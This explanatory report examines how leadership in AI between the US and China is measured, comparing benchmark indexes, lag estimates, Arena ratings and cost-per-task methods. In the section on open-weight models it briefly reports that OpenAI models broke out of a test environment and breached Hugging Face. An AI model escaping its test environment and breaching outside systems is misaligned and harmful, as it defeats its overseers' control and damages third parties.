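# Peak capability, capability per dollar or deployment at scale: what it means to lead in AI

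## What can it mean to lead in AI?

Leading in artificial intelligence (AI) means being ahead of other companies or countries in building or using AI systems, but the phrase has no settled definition. Some people use it to mean having the single most capable system. Others mean offering the most capability for the money, or having put the most capability to use. The comparison is usually between the United States and China. Alina Polyakova noted in a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, that no European firm or model was near the top of the rankings in August 2026.

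In the first half of 2026, three American institutions compared the US and China in AI and reached different conclusions. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reported that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had seen, and put it about eight months behind the best American models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the two countries as largely pursuing different goals, with American firms working toward artificial general intelligence (systems that match people at most cognitive tasks) and Chinese firms competing on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products.

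These assessments looked at different things. The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote on which model gave the better answer. CAISI gave the models tasks with checkable answers in five fields, from hacking to mathematics, and some of the tasks were not public. The Brookings commentary considered downloads, robotaxis and chip-saving engineering alongside model quality. Stanford and CAISI both tried to measure how good the best models are and still disagree, so the choice of what to measure explains only part of the disagreement, though a large part. In the same evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, despite its eight-month lag, cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. Polyakova asked in August who was winning and answered that it depends on what you measure.

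### What a model costs to make and to run

Training a model sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, on which its behaviour depends. Developers pay for most of this before anyone uses the model. Running the finished model is called inference, and every use costs money. Training and inference both use compute, which means the computing operations and also the chips that perform them. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between the two, and the share left for inference limits how much work its models can do.

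Models read and write text in tokens, small pieces often no longer than a short word, and developers charge per million tokens. In September 2026 OpenAI priced its GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. The price per token is a poor guide to the price of a task, because some models write far more than others before they answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that Astra wrote about 27,000 tokens per task and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 about 78,000, for the same score. Including the text the models read, each task cost $3.26 with Astra, of which about $1.35 was for writing, and $7.63 with Fable.

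A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks a model solves. Some organisations combine several benchmarks into an index.

Most of the top American models are closed, meaning customers send requests to servers the developer controls. Most of China's leading models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and change their trained parameters.

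### Three measures and an invented example

Peak capability is the best result that any of an actor's models can reach, whatever it costs to run. The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached at a given date, and the lag is the number of months between one actor reaching a level and another reaching it. CAISI's eight months is a lag in peak capability. Who leads in peak capability depends a good deal on the mix of tasks. On the October index of Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines nine benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the top overall score but came first on only three. Five other models led the remaining six, including the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro on a test of command-line work, so the index could have had a different leader if the benchmarks had been weighted differently.

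Price-performance is how much capability a given amount of money buys. Analysts usually fix a level of performance and look for the cheapest model that reaches it.

Deployed capability is how much work an actor's models do, or could do on the chips available. It is the hardest of the three to observe. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that surveys of AI adoption in the two countries contradict one another, though Y. Tony Yang wrote in Asia Times that "America is building AI; China is deploying it". Token counts are more reliable, but each covers only one channel. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, handling about 85 trillion tokens there in 30 days.

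Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, illustrate the differences. Each has one model, and customers bring all three the same kind of task.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 90% | 75% | 70% |
| Cost of one attempt | $10 | $0.50 | $1 |
| Attempts a day | 1 million | 3 million | 20 million |
| Cost per solved task | $11.11 | $0.67 | $1.43 |
| Solved tasks a day | 0.9 million | 2.25 million | 14 million |

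The cost per solved task is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. A's model succeeds nine times in ten, so a success takes 1.11 attempts on average, and 1.11 attempts at $10 each cost $11.11. (The sum assumes that the customer can spot a failure for free and simply try again.)

A leads on peak capability. B leads on price-performance, since each solved task costs about a seventeenth as much as with A. C leads on deployed capability, with more than fifteen times A's output. C has the weakest model of the three and charges twice as much as B for each success, so its lead comes from volume alone. Volume depends on factors that tests of the model don't measure, such as a larger stock of chips or an app that people already have on their phones.

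Suppose the customers bring a harder set of tasks, on which A solves 40% and the others solve none. A's cost per solved task rises to $25, while B and C no longer have one because they can't solve the tasks at any price. If A still makes a million attempts a day, it solves 400,000 tasks and leads on all three measures. So rankings by price-performance and by deployed capability hold only for a stated level of difficulty.

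That zero may be misleading, however. At $0.50 per attempt, B would need to succeed only 2% of the time to match A's $25 per success, and C would need 4%. A small benchmark can easily miss success rates that low. A model with a 2% chance on each task would fail every task in a set of fifty more than a third of the time. Such a low success rate is useful only if the customer can pick out the one good answer from about fifty attempts.

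A real index had a similar jump in difficulty in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis replaced several of its benchmarks with harder ones and moved most of the index to tests whose questions or answers developers cannot see. The best open-weight model had been 3 points behind the leader on the old tests and was 12 points behind on the new ones.

### The curve of score against cost

All this can be plotted on a chart with cost per task on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. Each dot is one model run at one setting. Many current models let the user choose how long they reason before answering, so one model can have several dots. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at its lowest setting, for $0.98 a task, and 58 at its highest, for $10.04. The non-profit ARC Prize, which tests models on unfamiliar puzzles and interactive games, joins such dots into lines on its *ARC-AGI-3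 Leaderboard*. The lines typically flatten as reasoning time grows, so each further dollar buys fewer points.

On the chart of score against cost, the Pareto frontier is the rising line that joins the models no other model beats on both measures. The name is confusing because "the frontier" usually means only the line's highest point.

Peak capability is the height of that highest point, however far to the right it sits. The leader on price-performance is the leftmost dot that reaches a chosen score, so it can change with the score. In October, the cheapest model scoring at least 55 was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at $1.27 a task. The cheapest scoring at least 58 was Claude Opus 5.5, at $10.04, about eight times as much for three or four more points. Three weeks later, different companies still led on peak capability and price-performance. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the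 Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, while OpenAI's models occupy most of the line, with Anthropic and Meta holding the rest.

The chart doesn't show deployed capability. Showing it would require a third quantity, such as dots sized by the amount of work each model does, and a very large dot may be well off the line. In the example, B's model is both better and cheaper than C's, so the line runs from B to A and C's dot would be well off it, even though C does most of the work.

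The right-hand end of the line also depends on how much the tester will spend, so "whatever it costs" in practice means up to somebody's budget. ARC Prize shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which leaves out anything a richer user could achieve by spending more. Spending more doesn't reliably raise the score, either. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, on nine benchmarks, and the most expensive run was on the line in only one of them.

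Neighbouring dots are often too close to tell apart. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) re-examined seven of those benchmarks, and for 27 of the 35 steps up the line, the data could not establish that the more expensive agent was better. On one coding benchmark, the leading agent cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points higher than a rival that cost $34.16, but with only 48 shared tasks, even a gap that wide could have been luck. The two agents are not necessarily equal, but first place on a small benchmark may be a poor guide to which agent would come first on a larger one.

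### Who counts as the actor

So far this section has compared developers, but most public argument is about countries, and each of the three measures combines differently across a country's companies. A country's peak capability is that of its best company. Its price-performance is that of its cheapest company at the chosen level of capability. Its deployed capability is the sum of its companies' deployed capability.

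If C is really ten firms of equal size in one country, each making 2 million attempts a day, then each firm solves 1.4 million tasks. B, with 2.25 million, becomes the leading company by deployed capability, although the models and the work have not changed. C's country still solves 14 million and still leads among countries.

The American and Chinese industries differ in much this way. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes an American frontier that is largely a contest among three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), while dozens of Chinese firms build competitive models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that was among the three most used on OpenRouter by the end of the month. Gul thinks there may never be one Chinese company that beats the top American ones on everything, because different firms will come first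 at different things, as ByteDance has with video. Having many competitive firms adds to a country's deployed capability and protects it against the failure of any one firm. It does much less for peak capability on a given task, because if ten firms' models each score 70%, the peak is still 70%.

Company rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

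Open-weight models make the question harder, because people who had no part in making them may benefit from their work. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia chips in the cloud. Airbnb's chief executive has said that its customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Polyakova reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, the industry's main repository of models. The clean-up needed a capable model with relaxed safety limits, and the one that worked was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

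Whether to credit that work to China or the United States depends on why one is asking. Counting by developer shows whose models the world relies on, while counting by operator shows whose economy benefits. The choice can reverse a ranking. If C's model were open-weight and firms in A's country ran 15 million of its 20 million daily attempts, a count by operator would credit A's country with 11.4 million solved tasks a day and C's country with 3.5 million.

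Open weights also set a minimum for peak capability, because anyone with enough chips can run the best model available for download. Epoch AI, a research group, found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. This lag is separate from the one between countries, which Epoch AI puts at seven months on average since 2023. The minimum rises only when a developer publishes the weights. On the October index the strongest model in the open-weight group was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best model that anyone could download scored 32, against 58 for the leader.

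## Who has the most capable model, and how is the gap measured?

As of early December 2026, the most capable released model is Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. It came out on 9 November and has the top score on the two best-known indexes, Epoch AI's and Artificial Analysis's. How far behind the best Chinese model is remains harder to establish. In May, CAISI put the gap at eight months. In October, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that it was two to three months, and the same article cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of around 3%. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

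### How many tests become one score

Averaging a model's benchmark scores is the obvious way to rank it, but it goes wrong quickly. Testers rarely run every model on every benchmark, and ten points on a hard test mean more than ten on an easy one. Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, gets round both problems by estimating the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. AI models take the place of the students. In the version that CAISI used, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

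1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing) by e, or about 2.7. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. CAISI's record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and each of its five fields counted equally. A model that skipped some benchmarks still gets a score, because all the models' results together determine the difficulty of the tasks it attempted.

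CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success, as in chess ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)) of succeeding on any given task. If DeepSeek's model succeeds 10% of the time on a task, GPT-5.5 succeeds 61% of the time. If DeepSeek's model succeeds 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 93% of the time, and if DeepSeek's succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time. The same gap in ability can therefore mean a difference of 51 percentage points on a hard task and 9 on an easy one.

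The 14 also means that, if the formula is right, GPT-5.5 solves about 14 of every 15 tasks that exactly one of the two models solves, however hard the tasks are.

The gap looks smaller in the raw benchmark scores. On a set of hacking challenges, where the two models were furthest apart, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek an estimated 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were only about five times DeepSeek's, rather than 14 times. Much of this discrepancy comes from mixing easy and hard tasks in one test. Suppose both models always solve a third of the tasks and never solve another third, and DeepSeek has an even chance on each of the rest. If GPT-5.5's odds on those remaining tasks are 14 times DeepSeek's, it would score 64% overall and DeepSeek 50%.

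### From points to months

CAISI calculated the lag by plotting each country's best models by release date, fitting a straight line through each set, and measuring the horizontal distance between the lines. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

A gap of 460 points and a lag of eight months imply that American models improved by about 58 points a month. If they had improved half as fast, the same gap would have been a lag of 16 months, so the lag depends on the leader's rate of improvement as well as the size of the gap. CAISI's margin of error on each score is 28 points either way, which is only about half a month at 58 points a month, so the choice of benchmarks matters much more than the statistical noise.

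The measured lag between Chinese and American models depends on the method used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) points out that a Chinese model almost never scores exactly the same as an earlier American model. Counting from the American model just above it gives a shorter lag, and counting from the one just below gives a longer one. Fitting trend lines avoids that choice but hides sudden jumps. All of these methods measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Estimating how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level requires a forecast. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 in about March 2027, a lag of eleven months, with a range from nine to fourteen.

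Lags also depend on when they are measured. They grow by a month for every month without a new Chinese release and drop on the day one arrives, so two careful analysts can disagree just because they looked a few weeks apart.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to all the results it has for each benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 on the resulting scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

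The main rival, the Artificial Analysis index, combines benchmarks that the firm selects. In July, scaling01 criticised it for giving 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems and for ignoring how difficult each benchmark is, though he accepted that its rankings match users' experience well. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defends the index as a more useful synthesis "than any other metric in existence today". For measuring peak capability, the case for Epoch AI's design is stronger, because it distinguishes a point on a hard test from a point on an easy one.

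According to Epoch AI, every model to reach the top of its index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In early 2026, open-weight models lagged by four months, which Epoch AI equated to 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. But Epoch AI also found that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months rather than four. The same index can therefore give two estimates of the gap, depending on whether one starts from the points or the months.

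CAISI and Epoch AI agree closely on DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though CAISI's eight-month gap is longer than Epoch AI's averages. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on Epoch AI's index, just under GPT-5, which is also the model CAISI matched it with. The estimates differ because V4 Pro was probably not the best Chinese model of its month on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.0, although the margins of error overlap.

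### Thirty-nine Arena points

The AI Index bases its claim that the gap has "effectively closed" on a different kind of score, Arena's public votes. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led China's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points in March 2026, compared with an American lead of more than 300 points in May 2023.

Each 400 points in an Arena rating also multiplies the odds by ten, but these are the odds of winning a vote. A model with a 39-point lead should win about 56% of the votes (1/(1 + 10^(−39/400))), and one with a 300-point lead should win 85%. The gap has narrowed, and 56% is close to an even split.

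The 2.7% is 39 points divided by a rating of roughly 1,450, and it means very little. Only differences between ratings affect the predicted votes, so the starting point of the scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 to every rating and the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%, or subtract 1,000 and it would grow to almost 9%. A percentage gap makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as the number of tasks solved, and even there it depends on how hard the tasks are.

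The 56% measures what people prefer when they bring their own questions, and many of those questions are easy for any good model. If the better model won nine votes in ten on the hardest 15% of questions and voters split evenly on the rest, it would win 56% overall. So a near tie on Arena is compatible with a wide gap on difficult work, which is what CAISI was testing.

### Why the tests disagree

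Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On the Artificial Analysis index it came third in the world, and scaling01 put its lag at about a month and a half. On Epoch AI's index the nearest American record-holders were GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Kimi K3 led every rival at designing web pages but trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

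The margin of error is also wide. By September, Epoch AI estimated Kimi K3's score at 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. That interval spans five points, or about four months of progress at the frontier, so a model estimated to be five months behind could just as well be three or seven months behind.

Some of the disagreement comes from developers choosing their own tests. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent work, and scaling01 found no benchmark for long documents and little serious mathematics. V4 Pro was about level with two-month-old American models in DeepSeek's results, but eight months behind in CAISI's. Z.ai placed the coding ability of GLM-5.2, released in June, between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026)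 found the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. On CAISI's own coding test, it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai had named.

That coding test, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a working program in another programming language, and CAISI keeps the tasks private. Secrecy matters because a model's training data may include a public benchmark's questions and answers, or its developer may train it on very similar tasks. The May evaluation is consistent with that. On six public tests of science, mathematics and software repair, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by between 0 and 7 percentage points. It led by 78% to 44% on PortBench, and by 79% to 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen.

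The evidence doesn't show that leaked answers explain the whole difference. The widest gap was on the hacking challenges, and that benchmark is public. PortBench and the hacking test both involve long, multi-step tasks, while most of the public tests on which the two models were close consist of exam questions. A long private task can separate models because it is private or because it is long, and nine benchmarks are too few to tell which matters more.

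Easy tests also hide gaps. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, both models scored between 96% and 100%, which leaves almost no room for a difference. This problem is getting worse as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Item response theory doesn't solve this. If a model solves every task, its best-fitting ability is infinite, because any higher value fits the results slightly better. Only harder tasks or an extra assumption can bring the estimate down. A perfect score therefore gives only a lower limit on the leader's ability, and rivals look closer than they are. This is probably partly why the gap to open-weight models widened when Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests in October.

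All these indexes also assume that ability is a single quantity. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tested that assumption by rebuilding Epoch AI's model with more than one dimension, and found four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests. Kimi K3's uneven record fits this finding. A single figure for the lag is an average of several lags, weighted toward the abilities the tester sampled most.

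### Is CAISI a fair judge?

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and its results tend to favour American companies. In its first release on DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI reported that the company's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, under a headline that included the words "Finds Shortcomings and Risks". Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes the reaction to the May evaluation on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, where a top-voted thread called it "a hit piece" and critics objected to the private benchmarks. Chinese editors have made similar objections to other American assessments. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology site, carried a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that put China three to twelve months behind. In a note, the editor warned that the report started from American interests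 and did not represent objective facts.

CAISI took some precautions against bias. It chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not drop the tests on which DeepSeek did well. It ran the model with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to check that it had installed the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of Z.ai's results, and on the mathematics tests it used Z.ai's instructions to the model, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower. It also published findings unfavorable to American models, such as DeepSeek's lower cost on most tests.

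Fixing the tests in advance stops an evaluator from choosing them to suit the results, but the selection can still favor some models. None of the nine benchmarks in the May evaluation tests Chinese-language work. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese state research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in that area. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself. In the July assessment, CAISI also ran the American models with some of their safety filters switched off. That is reasonable for measuring peak capability, but the public can't buy those versions.

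The best check on CAISI's estimates is whether an evaluator outside the government gets similar results. Epoch AI also placed DeepSeek V4 Pro just below GPT-5, and it gave GLM-5.2 a score of 152.0, between GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). That puts GLM-5.2 seven or eight months behind on Epoch AI's index, compared with six on CAISI's. Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3, though only on hacking, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model well below the American frontier. The charge of bias is a fair warning about the choice of tests, but the size of the lag shows little sign of it.

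### The standing in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of the previous record-holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November and can now give the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. In September, Artificial Analysis had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, so the two indexes can disagree even when Epoch AI is almost certain which model is more capable.

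Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Artificial Analysis index, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and Artificial Analysis found it slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon, another recent Google model.

The best American score on Epoch AI's index rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, with Fable 5.2. The earlier trend would have given roughly 168 by mid-November, so the model arrived about five months early. One model is weak evidence that progress has sped up, as Epoch AI's staff caution.

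Meanwhile, much of the news was about China catching up. ABC News ran a September story with a headline saying that China "closes the technology gap with the US". China Daily reported in October that the gap had fallen from 15% earlier in the year to 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Yet on Artificial Analysis's harder index in October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 21% below the leader. Neither percentage is a good measure of ability, and getting both 3% and 21% within a few weeks shows how little can be concluded from either.

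Kimi K3 was 5 points behind the best American model on Epoch AI's index when it came out in July, and Fable 5.2 is now about 17 points above it. American models had reached Kimi K3's level by February or March, so the lag would now be nine or ten months if Chinese models had not improved since July. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good deal stronger than Kimi K3, and Z.ai and Tencent have also released new models since the summer. A lag of five to nine months fits this evidence better than Zhang's two or three.

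### Models that outsiders cannot test

Every figure so far concerns released models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

A public ranking therefore depends on release decisions as well as capability. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is the public lag plus the difference in delay. Suppose the public lag is five months, American companies wait four months before release and Chinese companies wait one. The true lag is then eight months. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped releasing new models, the public rankings would show China catching up and then overtaking, even if the real gap were growing. The rankings could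 also put the American companies in the wrong order.

For about two months in 2026, Anthropic's staff probably had a more capable model than any in the rankings. They had Claude Mythos Preview, or an earlier version of it, from 24 February. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations, and released Fable 5, a public model of similar strength, on 9 June. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index. The best public score was about 156 in late February and 159 in March, and no public model reached 161 until GPT-5.5 Pro did on 23 April.

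Governments can test some models that the public can't use. CAISI included Mythos Preview in its July assessment of GLM-5.2 while Mythos Preview was still restricted. Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, against 78% for GPT-5.5, a difference within the margin of error. On a public test of software repair, it scored 90%, against 87% for Claude Opus 4.8. Its lead over most models was larger in hacking, but elsewhere it was only slightly ahead of the models anyone could buy.

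Anthropic also scores its models on its own version of Epoch AI's index. This internal version uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, too few results link the two scales for their scores to be directly comparable. scaling01 converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale anyway and got a range of 158 to 166 for Mythos Preview, equivalent to about seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

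## Who delivers the most capability per dollar?

Comparisons of capability per dollar cover only released models, because unreleased ones have no price. In November 2026, OpenAI offered the cheapest way to reach most levels of performance. In August, the cheapest model with a good score had been Chinese, and one news report put the Chinese discount at 99%. Much of the disagreement about who is cheaper comes from confusing the listed price per token, the cost of a finished task, and the developer's cost of running the model.

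### Token prices, task costs and running costs

Besides their prices for reading and writing tokens, many developers list a third, much lower price for text the model has read before, because they can store (cache) the results of processing it and use them again. This matters most for agents, which send their whole history back to the model at every step. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, costs $8 per million tokens read, $0.40 per million re-read from the cache and $40 per million written.

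The cost of a task is the sum of each of those prices multiplied by the number of tokens of that kind, which can vary a lot. For *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had several models draw a pelican riding a bicycle. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, but at the highest reasoning setting the newer model's drawing cost 89 cents and the older one's cost 63. One setting lower, the newer model's drawing cost 18 cents and the older one's cost 34. Single drawings are weak evidence about averages, but they show that a lower token price doesn't guarantee a lower bill.

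In larger samples, too, differences in token price don't match differences in cost per task. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but in late September Artificial Analysis put Astra at $3.26 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.99, only 1.6 times as much. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Sol have identical listed prices for reading and writing, but GPT-6.1 Sol cost less per task, $0.72 against $1.05, even though it wrote 10 to 30% more tokens. The saving must have come from reading, where OpenAI had halved the charge for cached text.

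The developer's own cost is what it pays for the chips, electricity and staff that keep the model running. Outsiders rarely see this figure. The price can be well above this cost, giving the developer a profit, or below it, with investors covering the difference.

### The cost of a correct answer

The invented example of developers A, B and C divided the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, turned that sum into a method for comparing models with each other and with people. If an attempt by model m at problem p costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, and each attempt is independent of the last, the model needs 1/R attempts on average. The expected cost of one correct answer, the cost-of-pass, is therefore

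v(m, p) = C(m, p) / R(m, p)

They calculate this for each problem because failures aren't spread evenly across problems. A model that scores 75% on a benchmark may solve three quarters of the problems every time and never solve the rest. Retrying the problems it never solves wastes money, and their cost-of-pass is infinite.

One infinite value would make a benchmark's average infinite, so Erol and colleagues added a human expert who always succeeds. The expert's cost is an hourly wage multiplied by the time the problem takes. A problem's "frontier cost-of-pass" is the lowest cost among the models and the expert, and a benchmark's is the average over its problems.

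Paying an expert to do the tasks a model fails can change which model is the better buy. Suppose model A solves 90% of tasks at $10 an attempt and model B solves 75% at $0.50. B's cost per solved task is about a seventeenth of A's. But if retrying never helps and the customer pays an expert $100 for each failed task, the average cost per task is $20 with A ($10 plus a tenth of $100) and $25.50 with B ($0.50 plus a quarter of $100). A is cheaper if the expert charges more than about $63 a task.

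Erol and colleagues found much the same with real models. They tested ten models released in 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks. Three were light models, which cost less than $1 per million tokens, three were large general-purpose models, and four were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Every type was accurate on two-digit addition, so the cheapest was easily the best value. Llama 3.1 8B did each sum for about $0.00005, roughly a four-hundredth of the cost of OpenAI's o1.

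On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, the order was reversed. A customer who used a light model and paid an expert when it failed would have spent between $10.67 and $15.33 per problem, most of it on the expert. With the reasoning model o3-mini, the cost was $2.03. When Erol and colleagues recalculated with Indian wages, light models became slightly more attractive, because experts cost less to hire when a model fails.

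They also tested ways of getting more out of the cheaper models. Having a model answer three or four times and taking the most common answer did not reduce the cost on any of the six benchmarks. Asking a model to estimate how many tokens it would need, and then to stay within that budget, cut the cost by half on GPQA-Diamond and by two thirds on school word problems.

### CAISI's two comparisons

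CAISI has compared the costs of DeepSeek's models with American ones twice, and the results went in opposite directions.

| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model | V3.1 | V4 Pro |
| American model | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.4 mini |
| Benchmarks compared | 13 | 7 |
| Result | American model 35% cheaper on average | DeepSeek cheaper on 5 of 7, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% dearer |

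In its 2025 announcement, CAISI referred only to "one U.S. reference model", which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. A 35% saving means the DeepSeek model cost about 54% more for similar performance. In about seven months, DeepSeek went from more expensive on average to cheaper on most tests. The size of the change is unclear because CAISI's summaries give an average for one year and a range for the other.

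For the second comparison, CAISI ruled out every American model that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, whose overall ability score was close to DeepSeek's (749 against 800). The two developers' prices per million tokens were:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Read for the first time | $1.74 | $0.75 |
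| Re-read from the cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Written | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new text, but about a fifth as much for cached text and 23% less for text the model wrote. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on the task, even if both use the same number of tokens. Summarising a 50,000-token document in 2,000 tokens would cost 9.4 cents with DeepSeek and 4.7 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent that reads 20,000 new tokens, re-reads 500,000 cached tokens and writes 20,000 would cost about 11 cents with DeepSeek and 14 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

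CAISI averaged the costs over the tasks that both models solved. This is fair in that both models did the same work, but it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. The omission probably matters little for two models of similar ability, but it would make the weaker model look cheaper than it is if their abilities were far apart.

A bigger weakness is the choice of benchmarks. CAISI ran nine but left two out of the cost comparison. It excluded PortBench because the comparison method can't yet handle tests with partial marks, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. Those were the only two with non-public tasks, so the comparison uses only public benchmarks, where DeepSeek had looked closest to the American frontier. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 did not cover cost, so the May figures are its latest.

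### Where a hundredfold advantage goes

Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported that DeepSeek charged about 28 cents on its new V4 Flash, a smaller model than V4 Pro, for output that cost $25 on Claude Opus 4.8. That ratio, about 89 to one, is far outside CAISI's range.

The ratio compares the token prices of V4 Flash and a stronger model. Using cost per task instead lowers it only modestly, to about 64. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Opus 4.8 at $1.78 per task on its index, with a score of 56. In August, Willison described a chart from the same firm that put V4 Flash at roughly $0.028 per task, with a score of 50.

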